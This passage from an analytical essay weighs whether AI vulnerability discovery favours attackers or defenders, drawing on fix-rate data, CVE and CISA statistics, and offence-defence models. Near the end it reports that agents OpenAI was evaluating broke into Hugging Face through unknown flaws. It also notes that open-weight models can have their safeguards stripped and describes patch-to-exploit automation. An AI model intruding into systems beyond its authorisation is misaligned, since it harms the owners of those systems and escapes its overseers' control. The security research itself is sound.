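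The counts also cover different lengths of time. Those for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot cover 90 days for each report, whereas Anthropic's totals include reports sent only days before the count. By May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%. By November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%, even though the number of reports had more than tripled. The share will probably keep rising as maintainers work through the older reports.

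OSS-Fuzz also has the advantage that its projects choose to join and its reports go straight into their normal work. Most of the bugs it finds come from recent changes, which the programmer may still remember. Anthropic's models often find mistakes that are many years old, and whoever made them may have left the project.

Outside review probably explains some of the difference between Anthropic's own two groups, 25% and 5%, because the directly sent reports may contain false positives. But it may not explain all of it, since Anthropic also sends reports directly when maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and the two groups may differ in severity and age. A fair test would assign similar findings at random to review or direct reporting and give maintainers the same time to respond.

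The two closest figures in the table are syzbot's 26% and the 25% for Anthropic's reviewed findings. syzbot's bugs come from a fuzzer, so their low share of fixes can't be due to a language model's mistakes. Sending people many reports they didn't ask for may be enough to produce a low share. By contrast, curl had asked to join OSS Scanner, and its developers dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems in the November batch within a month, although almost none of them were vulnerabilities.

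## Models of whether attackers or defenders gain

Barak doubted that automated discovery would favour attackers, because he expected both sides to have the same tools. In a simple model, the same tools can still favour either side, depending on how good the tools are and how many flaws get fixed.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If the defenders fix everything they find, the attackers can use only what the defenders missed:

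flaws only the attackers know = 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With poor tools (*p* = 0.1), the attackers find 100 flaws and the defenders find 10 of the same ones, which leaves 90 the attackers can use. At *p* = 0.5, the attackers find 500 and can use 250. At *p* = 0.9, they find 900, but the defenders have fixed all but 90 of these. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

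Maintainers do not fix everything, however. If they fix only a share *f* of the flaws the defenders find, the attackers can use 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*):

| Chance of finding each flaw | All finds fixed | Three quarters fixed | One quarter fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 313 | 438 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 293 | 698 |
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 750 |

The attackers' total keeps rising whenever maintainers fix less than half of the flaws that defenders find, however good the tools become. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, though that share was still growing.

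A head start can matter more than the quality of the tools. If there are 1,000 flaws and only the defenders have the good tool, so that they find 90% of the flaws and the attackers find 10%, the attackers will have 10 flaws that the defenders missed. With the percentages reversed because only the attackers have the tool, they will have 810. Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start when it limited access to Mythos Preview.

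### How the balance changes with investment

The version in which defenders fix everything is a special case of a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They asked what happens to the balance between offence and defence when both sides invest more. If a program has *N* flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them,

expected zero-days for the attacker = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

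Setting both *A* and *D* to 1,000*p* gives the formula above. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the rise and fall "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an invader gathers its forces at a gap. If both armies grow, the invader at first has more troops to send through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to close them all. Missile defence probably works differently, because a ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. In their general model, the defender is sure to gain eventually if it can cover every point of attack and covering a point makes it safe. In software, finding a flaw does not make anyone safe until somebody fixes it.

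The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, including diminishing returns. But diminishing returns can make the turning point far off. Böhme and Falk found that each additional flaw multiplied the number of machines a fuzzer needed, so defenders who relied on fuzzing alone might never find half of the flaws. A better search method would let them reach that halfway point sooner.

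### Few flaws or many

If defenders find and fix 500 flaws in a program that has 1,000, they make a large difference. If the program has 100,000, an attacker who also finds 500 can expect the defenders to have fixed only two or three of them. The security researchers Dan Geer and Jon Callas, writing in the magazine of the computing association USENIX (2017), said the fundamental question was whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". If they are sparse, each fix brings the program closer to having none, but if they are dense, the two thought that hunting for them was not worthwhile. They added a third possibility, that flaws are sparse but people write new code faster than researchers can search it.

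One test is whether reports of flaws become rarer as a program ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined such reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He found no clear decline in any of them and could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate. However, his data were noisy, and the public database he used did not reliably show when a flaw had entered the code.

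Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on one system, OpenBSD. They followed it for seven and a half years and used its record of code changes to date each flaw. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Half of these reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found. They could not measure how hard people were searching, so less searching may explain some of the fall. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. It found that both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

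This evidence suggests that the supply of flaws is limited, but only for flaws that people could find with the methods they had. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most or all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it. After years of fuzzing, curl had a record number of confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026. A fall in reports may mean only that one search method has found most of the flaws it can.

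The supply also depends on how quickly programmers add to it. Geer and Callas borrow a rule from the study of disease, which for software becomes

flaws present = new flaws per year × average years each one survives.

The number of flaws in a program can fall a long way without approaching zero. If programmers add 100 flaws a year and each survives for ten years, the number settles at 1,000. If AI tools cut survival to two years, it settles at 200. If AI-written code also triples the number of flaws added each year, it settles at 600.

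In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove a related result about attacks on AI systems, though the mathematics would apply to any list of flaws. Suppose each round of testing has at least a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and every repair works and lasts. Then about 110 rounds are enough to remove all of 1,000 flaws with 99% probability. If the chance is only 1%, about 1,150 rounds are needed. If new flaws keep appearing, testers still eventually remove each one, but some flaws may always remain.

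### Whether two searchers find the same flaws

If attackers and defenders search independently, the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders also find equals the defenders' *p*. Studies of how often people rediscover flaws that others have found therefore give a rough idea of which side of the turning point software is on.

The best-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND of a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. It estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year, and that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of discovery and disclosure in the first 90 days was below 1%. Taken at face value, these figures put the software of 2017 far below the turning point, in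 the range where better tools for both sides would help attackers.

These rediscovery rates may be too low. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) warned that the study compared private flaws with public ones, when ideally it would have compared several private collections. Two secret collections could overlap with each other much more than either does with the public record. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate in the same year. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a practitioner from Exodus, a firm that had supplied a zero-day to the police, said a flaw typically stays secret for closer to one year. Estimates should also be compared over the same period, because a steady 5.7% a year compounds to about 44% over ten years.

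Rescorla's doubts about hunting for flaws depended on this rate. Publishing a flaw along with its patch exposes everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too, in which case secret attacks come first and public ones follow. On his assumptions, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

chance of rediscovery × (damage from secret attacks + damage from public attacks) > damage from public attacks.

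If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80%. That threshold is far above both 2017 estimates of the chance of rediscovery within a year, but it is much easier to reach if many people run the same AI model on the same code.

Searches for vulnerabilities were not fully independent even before people shared AI models. Ozment tested this on eight years of OpenBSD flaws and found that some types of discovery depended on others. Shared AI models probably make the overlap between searches much larger. For example, Linux maintainers saw several people report the same bug on the same day. According to a post quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex Security also identified code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that the developers of the network program dnsmasq later fixed.

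Defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose each side finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws. If the searches are independent, about 250 flaws will be found by both sides, leaving attackers with 250 that defenders missed. If both sides use the same model and 400 of their finds are the same, attackers are left with only 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that automated tools might increase this overlap, which is partly why they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

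An attacker can respond by searching differently. AISLE's success in curl showed that another system can find flaws after the popular tools report none. Attackers and defenders may also be least likely to find the same flaws when those flaws are most valuable. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market that the bug-bounty company built with researchers from MIT and Harvard. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that attackers and defenders in this model shared 9% of their finds in young software but only 0.8% in mature software. HackerOne concluded that paying for better search tools would shrink attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than relying on bounties. The model predates today's AI tools, so its percentages are weak evidence of the overlap now.

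### The case for defenders

*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, argued that defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Attackers will never again be able to use the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox, and Schneier expects developers to make automatic finding and fixing of flaws a normal part of writing software. He expects a more dangerous period first, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. He was gloomier in October 2025, when he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI threatened to tip the balance completely towards attackers. Anthropic also expects defenders to gain more in the long run, but it sells the models and so has an interest in saying this.

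The strongest reason for this optimism is that developers can search their code before anyone else has it. If they find and fix 900 of 1,000 flaws before release, users don't have to install patches for those 900, and attackers can't learn about them from the patches. Developers also have the tests, the build system and the authority to change the design. The benefit depends on how much of the software in use is new, and on whether developers search each version before they release it.

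Defenders can also share the cost of searching, since one fix protects everyone who installs it. But Schneier points out that attackers spread their costs too, by using one flaw against many targets. Fixing a flaw in a widely used component may require many companies to cooperate, which exploiting it does not. If defenders do not share what they find, each must pay for its own search. He therefore thinks the outcome depends partly on how well each side coordinates.

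### The case for attackers

Attackers may need only one flaw, so reducing the attackers' total from 250 to 90 may not stop them. If there were 1,000 flaws and both sides had equal tools, each side would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws before the attackers had less than a 10% chance of holding one that the defenders had missed.

One flaw is often not enough to break in, however. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* models a break-in as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attack succeeds if any path into the system works, but a path works only if every step along it does. If there are 100 independent paths of three steps, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each step, the attacker gets in about 10% of the time. If AI doubles the chance at each step to 20%, that rises to about 55%. Adding a fourth step of the same difficulty to every path brings it down to about 15%. The argument that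 attackers need only one success therefore depends on how many barriers stand behind each flaw, and on whether the same tool gets through all of them.

A patch can also help an attacker, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Open-source projects sometimes publish the patch before they announce the flaw, which gives anyone watching the code a head start. Schneier, Adkins and Evron argue that defenders can no longer count on having time to install patches after a flaw becomes known. Their argument depends on whether attackers can turn a patch into an exploit before users install the patch.

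The defenders' search makes an updated browser safer, but it makes a device that never receives updates, such as an old router, less safe. If the defenders publish a patch for every flaw they find, attackers can use the flaws found by either side against the device. In the model, this gives them 190 flaws at *p* = 0.1, 750 at *p* = 0.5 and 990 at *p* = 0.9, and the number rises with *p* without a turning point.

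Ptacek's forecast makes this more worrying, since an agent has no reason to avoid dull targets such as printers and routers. Schneier notes that no security team looks after the software in many such devices, and that some of it can't be patched. How much attackers gain depends on how many of these devices remain in use and how easily outsiders can reach them.

### Capacity to check and fix

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the capacity to check reports, fix flaws and release patches is increasingly scarce, so finding flaws may no longer be the main limit on defenders. They divide the work of removing a flaw into five parts: producing a suspicion, checking it, showing how much harm it could do, preparing a fix, and getting maintainers to review and release it. AI has greatly reduced the work in the first part, but the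 later parts still take a lot of people's time.

They illustrate this with Opus 4.6's search of Firefox, in which Mozilla accepted 22 vulnerabilities from 112 reports. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, so they try a range of $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. If an expert took half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would add $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. At the top of both ranges, making the search free would save only about a quarter of the combined cost, which does not include writing patches.

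In the model with 1,000 flaws, this argument concerns *f*, the share of finds that get fixed. Pesoli and colleagues want companies to check their findings and write candidate patches before sending them to open-source maintainers. They would judge such programmes by the number of fixes accepted per hour of maintainers' time. This seems a better measure of defenders' progress than the number of flaws found, although it does not show whether users install the fixes.

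Majumdar and Chavan also model a defender who splits a budget between searching for flaws before an attack and repairing after one, while the attacker decides how hard to search. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten the time a system stayed compromised without making a compromise less likely, which limits its use as a substitute for finding flaws first.

Pesoli and colleagues also doubt that cheaper discovery helps attackers as much as it seems to, because attackers choose the cheapest reliable way in. They cite a 2025 Verizon report, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, abusing login details in 22% and phishing in 16%. A criminal who can buy a stolen password gains little from another zero-day. Finished exploits for well-defended products also cost far more than suspected bugs. In 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7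 million for iPhone zero-days.

The argument that attackers have cheaper ways in still seems sound, but the argument that exploits are expensive has weakened. Pesoli and colleagues cite Opus 4.6's attempts on Firefox, which cost about $4,000 and produced only two crude exploits, as evidence that exploits remain hard to make. Mythos Preview later did far better at a similar task. Both tests left out some of the browser's defences, so they don't show how much a complete attack would cost. If that cost falls far enough, attackers who now rely on stolen passwords may start to use new flaws instead.

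### Effects that one model leaves out

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each of them. He did the same for 48 broader claims about cyber conflict. The result was a list of 44 expected effects, and Lohn, a researcher at CSET, concluded that no single answer covers them all. He calls his judgements preliminary, and he made them before the AI discoveries of 2026. Several of the arguments depend on things that the model with 1,000 flaws leaves out:

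| Argument | Side it favours | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders shape the systems that attackers must enter | Defenders | How easily owners can redesign or remove weak parts |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defenders | How quickly they notice an intruder |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders | How much they share with one another |
| Defenders have to keep systems running | Attackers | How long they must test a patch before installing it |
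| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attackers | How long they take to approve a change |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Attackers | How unevenly organisations protect themselves |

AI could push these factors in different directions. An agent that watches a network all night would help defenders notice intruders, but it would not shorten a hospital's approval process. Lohn also points out that people measure the balance between attackers and defenders by different things, including money spent, damage done and inconvenience. Defenders might suffer fewer break-ins and still be worse off if preventing them became much more expensive.

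The answer also differs between defenders. Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related criticism of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, that it matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A browser maker that searches its own code and updates its users automatically could pass the turning point while a small clinic running old software stays well short of it, even if both face attackers with the same AI model.

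## Public records of disclosures, fixes and attacks

Public records give the dates when a flaw was disclosed, fixed and first seen under attack, so they should show whether AI tools have begun to favour attackers or defenders. In 2026 the number of disclosures more than doubled, but the usual times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack hardly changed.

### What the catalogues count and miss

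A CVE record describes one publicly disclosed vulnerability and is not evidence of an attack. Software companies issue records for their own products, and other organisations issue them for flaws in other people's software. The CVE catalogue leaves out flaws that finders keep secret and reports that maintainers haven't dealt with yet. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, adds that companies which run software on their own servers often fix AI-found flaws there without requesting a record.

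The count also rises when organisations issue records more readily. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck issued more records in 2026 so that defenders could learn of more flaws. Flaws that would once have gone unrecorded then add to the total, even if nobody has become better at finding flaws.

The US cyber-defence agency, CISA, keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, so it misses attacks that nobody notices or reports. VulnCheck leaves real vulnerable machines on the internet as bait. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 flaws with no earlier record of attack, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Changes in CISA's list are therefore only a rough guide to changes in attacks.

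### Where the extra disclosures came from

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. In September, experts expected 96,000 new records for the whole year, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. At October's rate, the total would have passed that figure by the middle of November.

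Every class of vulnerability contributed to the increase, but two thirds of it came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. VulnCheck's place on that list suggests that better record-keeping explains part of the growth.

Epoch AI (2026) avoids some of this problem by counting only flaws of high or critical severity published by 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the most these organisations had published in one month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but that more people may also have been looking for flaws.

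Few of the records credit an AI system with the discovery. There were 268 in 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026, when they made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total in each quarter. These records account for only 4% to 5% of the increase. AI's true share must be larger, though the records can't show by how much. Only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and a person who used an AI tool may not mention it.

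There is also indirect evidence that AI contributed. From 2019 to 2025, the number of records that companies and projects issued for their own software never grew by more than 30% in a year. In 2026 it rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Owners had always had access to their code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. A new tool explains such a sudden change better than a change in access, but the figures don't show whether the tool was better than older ones or companies spent more on searching.

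The number of different people and groups credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 to 10,326. The share of credits that went to finders with no earlier credit fell every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%, then rose to 70% in 2026. Some of these finders may be experienced people using a new name, but such a large reversal suggests that people can now find flaws with much less skill of their own. The tool may be supplying the skill they lack, so this is weak evidence about how much general ability the AI model needs.

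### Severity and age

The share of records rated critical or high (at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues still find a rise when they compare the same issuers or the same types of flaw. With the mix of issuers held fixed, the share had been growing by about four percentage points a year since 2023, and then it grew by 11 points.

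Exaggerated ratings could explain some of this. Issuers often score their own records, and curl's maintainers and other reviewers have found that models tend to overstate severity. If issuers relied on AI-written ratings, the share could rise without the flaws becoming more dangerous.

Google compared AI-found flaws with others in a study of records from January 2025 to August 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run code from a distance, compared with 26% of the rest. Google uses its own risk ratings:

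| Google's rating | Flaws probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium | 3% | 3% |

Flaws found by AI were more often of medium risk, but no more often of the highest risk. Lbath and colleagues found no difference in severity when they compared records that name an AI finder with other records from the same issuers. The two results are consistent if people mostly use AI agents to search important software, where any flaw is likely to matter more. Google's researchers also favour this explanation.

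Disclosures of severe flaws at least ten years old also rose, to between 6 and 11 times the 2025 monthly rate from July to October 2026. Most of this increase followed the general rise in disclosures, since the share of old flaws among those with a known age grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of the others. If the supply of old flaws is small, searchers should be running out of them, but this limited sample shows no sign of that yet.

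### Time from report to fix

In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software vendors, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers were faster. They fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and in 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days.

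The Zero Day Initiative's median covers only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it can stay steady while unfixed flaws accumulate. If a vendor receives 100 reports one year and 300 the next, and each year fixes 80 of them in about 100 days each, the median stays the same while the number of each year's reports left unfixed grows from 20 to 220. In practice, few of the flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers have been fixed.

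The programme also gives vendors 120 days before it may publish a flaw. Many will schedule their work around that deadline, whatever tools they have, so the median would probably change little unless they started to miss the deadline. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they are a poor test of how vendors handle reports from AI systems.

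A fix protects only those who install it. According to a Verizon report cited by Lbath and colleagues, in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. If organisations take months to install fixes, faster patching by vendors helps less than it seems to.

### Why the times to attack disagree

Lbath and colleagues also measured the time between a flaw's record appearing and CISA adding the flaw to its list of those known to have been attacked. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share listed by the day the record appeared was between 24% and 30%, with no trend. Public exploit code took a median of five days to appear in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

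Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, seem to show the opposite. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the firm's figure for mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before a patch was available.

VulnCheck's data are mixed on whether attacks are coming sooner. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that 23.6% of the flaws newly known to be under attack in 2024 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared, and that this share rose to 29% in 2025. Garrity found that the share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

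These series use different starting points, endpoints and averages:

| Series | Start | End | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | First known attack | Mean, including zero-days | 63 days in 2018, about −7 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing | Median of flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Garrity | CVE record | Earliest evidence of attack | Median, including old flaws | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

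Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit can fall even if attackers don't get any faster at exploiting a published patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, three of them 20 days before the patch and seven 20 days after it. The mean is 8 days. If they exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three 20 days after it the next year, the mean is minus 8 days, though only the share of zero-days has changed. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant studied from 2023 were zero-days.

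The CISA series can't show this kind of change. CISA identifies flaws by their CVE numbers, so a zero-day that attackers used secretly for a year and one they used for a day may both be listed soon after their CVE records appear. The series also doesn't reflect attacks on old flaws, because it omits any flaw that CISA lists after more than 90 days.

Garrity's median includes older flaws, which can explain why it fell while the share of very early attacks also fell. If attackers use fewer flaws that are several years old, the median drops even if they attack new flaws no sooner. Garrity counts about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to his counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

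The choice of average alone can make a large difference. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time to a CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to 5 days, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. A few flaws with very long delays can raise a mean by weeks while leaving the median almost unchanged.

So the data are consistent with one another. Mandiant's figures are evidence that more attacks now start before a patch exists, and the other two show little change in how soon attackers use a newly disclosed flaw. Neither trend can yet be attributed to AI. Mandiant's mean had already fallen to five days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher (2026) says in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

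### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use a tiny share of disclosed flaws. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 vulnerabilities in that month's Microsoft updates, and attackers had already used two of them. In Google's study, attackers had used about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026.

The number of attacked flaws is still growing. Google recorded 141 flaws that were both disclosed and attacked in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to 18. Flaws that Google rates as high risk rose faster, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the eight months of 2026.

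Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the same totals include these zero-days, attacks that began after a patch was available rose from about 3 a month to 7 and account for over half of the total growth. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and build exploits from the differences, which takes less searching than finding a zero-day. They base this on the pattern of attacks, which would look much the same if attackers had hired more people.

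VulnCheck's broader count includes old flaws that attackers used for the first time. It rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of new CVE records rose by 45%. Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for flaws in general.

The supply of known flaws doubled, but attacks increased much less. This supports the argument of Pesoli and colleagues that attackers are limited mainly by things other than a shortage of known flaws. If a shortage had been holding them back, doubling the supply should have led to many more attacks.

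### Attacks that used AI

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first time the company had seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a criminal group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. It bypassed the second step of a login in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Mistakes in how the group used the exploit probably disrupted the plan, and the tool's makers have since released a patch.

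Google was highly confident that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The exploit code contained a made-up severity score and looked like an example from a programming textbook. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a criminal could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

If a model did find this flaw, the case is interesting because traditional tools might miss logic flaws of this kind, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. The program relied on something it should have checked. Finding this flaw, like finding the login flaws that Mythos Preview reported, would have taken little knowledge of any particular organisation.

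Someone who knows roughly where a flaw is can find it far more easily. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. While handling a security problem, Madhavapeddy found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw well before the public patch was available, knowing only roughly what it was about. An attacker who had heard a rumour could have done the same.

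Madhavapeddy also reported that within about ten minutes of the developers sharing a fix for discussion, strangers began testing a website for that kind of flaw. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public projects for security fixes. Websites receive many such probes anyway, so the timing suggests this but doesn't prove it. Madhavapeddy's test of the rumour is stronger evidence, though it covers one flaw and an expert ran it.

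Rumours matter because maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the web language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Once a flaw that defenders found with AI becomes public, attackers can use it too. An AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Four days is not unusually fast, since CISA's median time from disclosure to attack has been two to five days since 2022.

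In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through previously unknown flaws. Lbath and colleagues also cite a report of AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. They accept that attackers now use such agents, but know of no source that attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to the agents.

### How soon attackers can download comparable models

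Anthropic and other companies restrict access to their strongest hacking models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. How long the restrictions delay attackers depends on how soon open-weight models match the restricted ones.

Lbath and colleagues estimated the delay from 104 record scores on twelve security tests. They assumed that the best score on any one test rises along a straight line, and that open-weight models follow the same line *d* months later:

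best closed score = *a* + *s* × *t*

best open-weight score = *a* + *s* × (*t* − *d*)

Here *t* is the date in months, *s* is the monthly improvement, and *a* sets the starting level, which differs between tests. If scores rise by 3 points a month and the delay is 8 months, open-weight models are always 24 points behind. The best-fitting delay was 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0.

The method gives one average for the period since 2024, so it would miss a gap that had narrowed recently. Other evaluators have estimated a gap of four to seven months, and GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. On real software, open-weight models took about ten months to match the first system that found flaws without human help and was usually right, and about 14 months to do so with an expert's accuracy. Those are upper limits, because a model may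 have been able to do the work before anyone published a demonstration.

Once attackers have such a model, they can use it to turn patches into exploits. Mythos Preview has done this with public browser patches within hours. GLM-5.3 has developed attacks on six versions of Firefox using only information that was public when each version came out.

### Defenders who kept up or attackers who had not started

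Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the times to fix and to attack flaws have stayed steady. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet have used AI on a large scale, or may have used it in ways that the catalogues don't record. They conclude that the records can't yet show which explanation is right.

The first explanation fits companies that search their own code. Three vendors have released fixes for their own products at many times their earlier rate, and Chrome's developers have become slightly faster despite receiving more reports. The explanation fits open-source maintainers much less well, because they have left most bulk reports unfixed. Even when a vendor keeps up, attackers can still exploit flaws it has already fixed if customers take months to install the patches.

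The dates favour the second explanation. For 2026, the series on time to attack covers only flaws recorded up to mid-July, when Mythos Preview was still restricted. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Most attackers therefore had no access to a model of that strength, so the series could hardly have shown the effects of such models.

Attacks that have already happened may also be missing from public records. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study which found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. If that is still roughly true, many zero-days that attackers used in 2026 will not become public until 2027.

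The rise in attacks on patched flaws in Google's data may mean that attackers have started to catch up, using the easier method first. Both explanations could also be true, if large vendors kept pace while most attackers still lacked good tools. Records from 2027 should help to distinguish them. If defenders have kept up, the number of attacked flaws should stay fairly steady even after attackers have had models as good as Mythos Preview for a year. If attackers were only late, that number should rise sharply, especially among zero-days and in software whose owners are slow to install patches.
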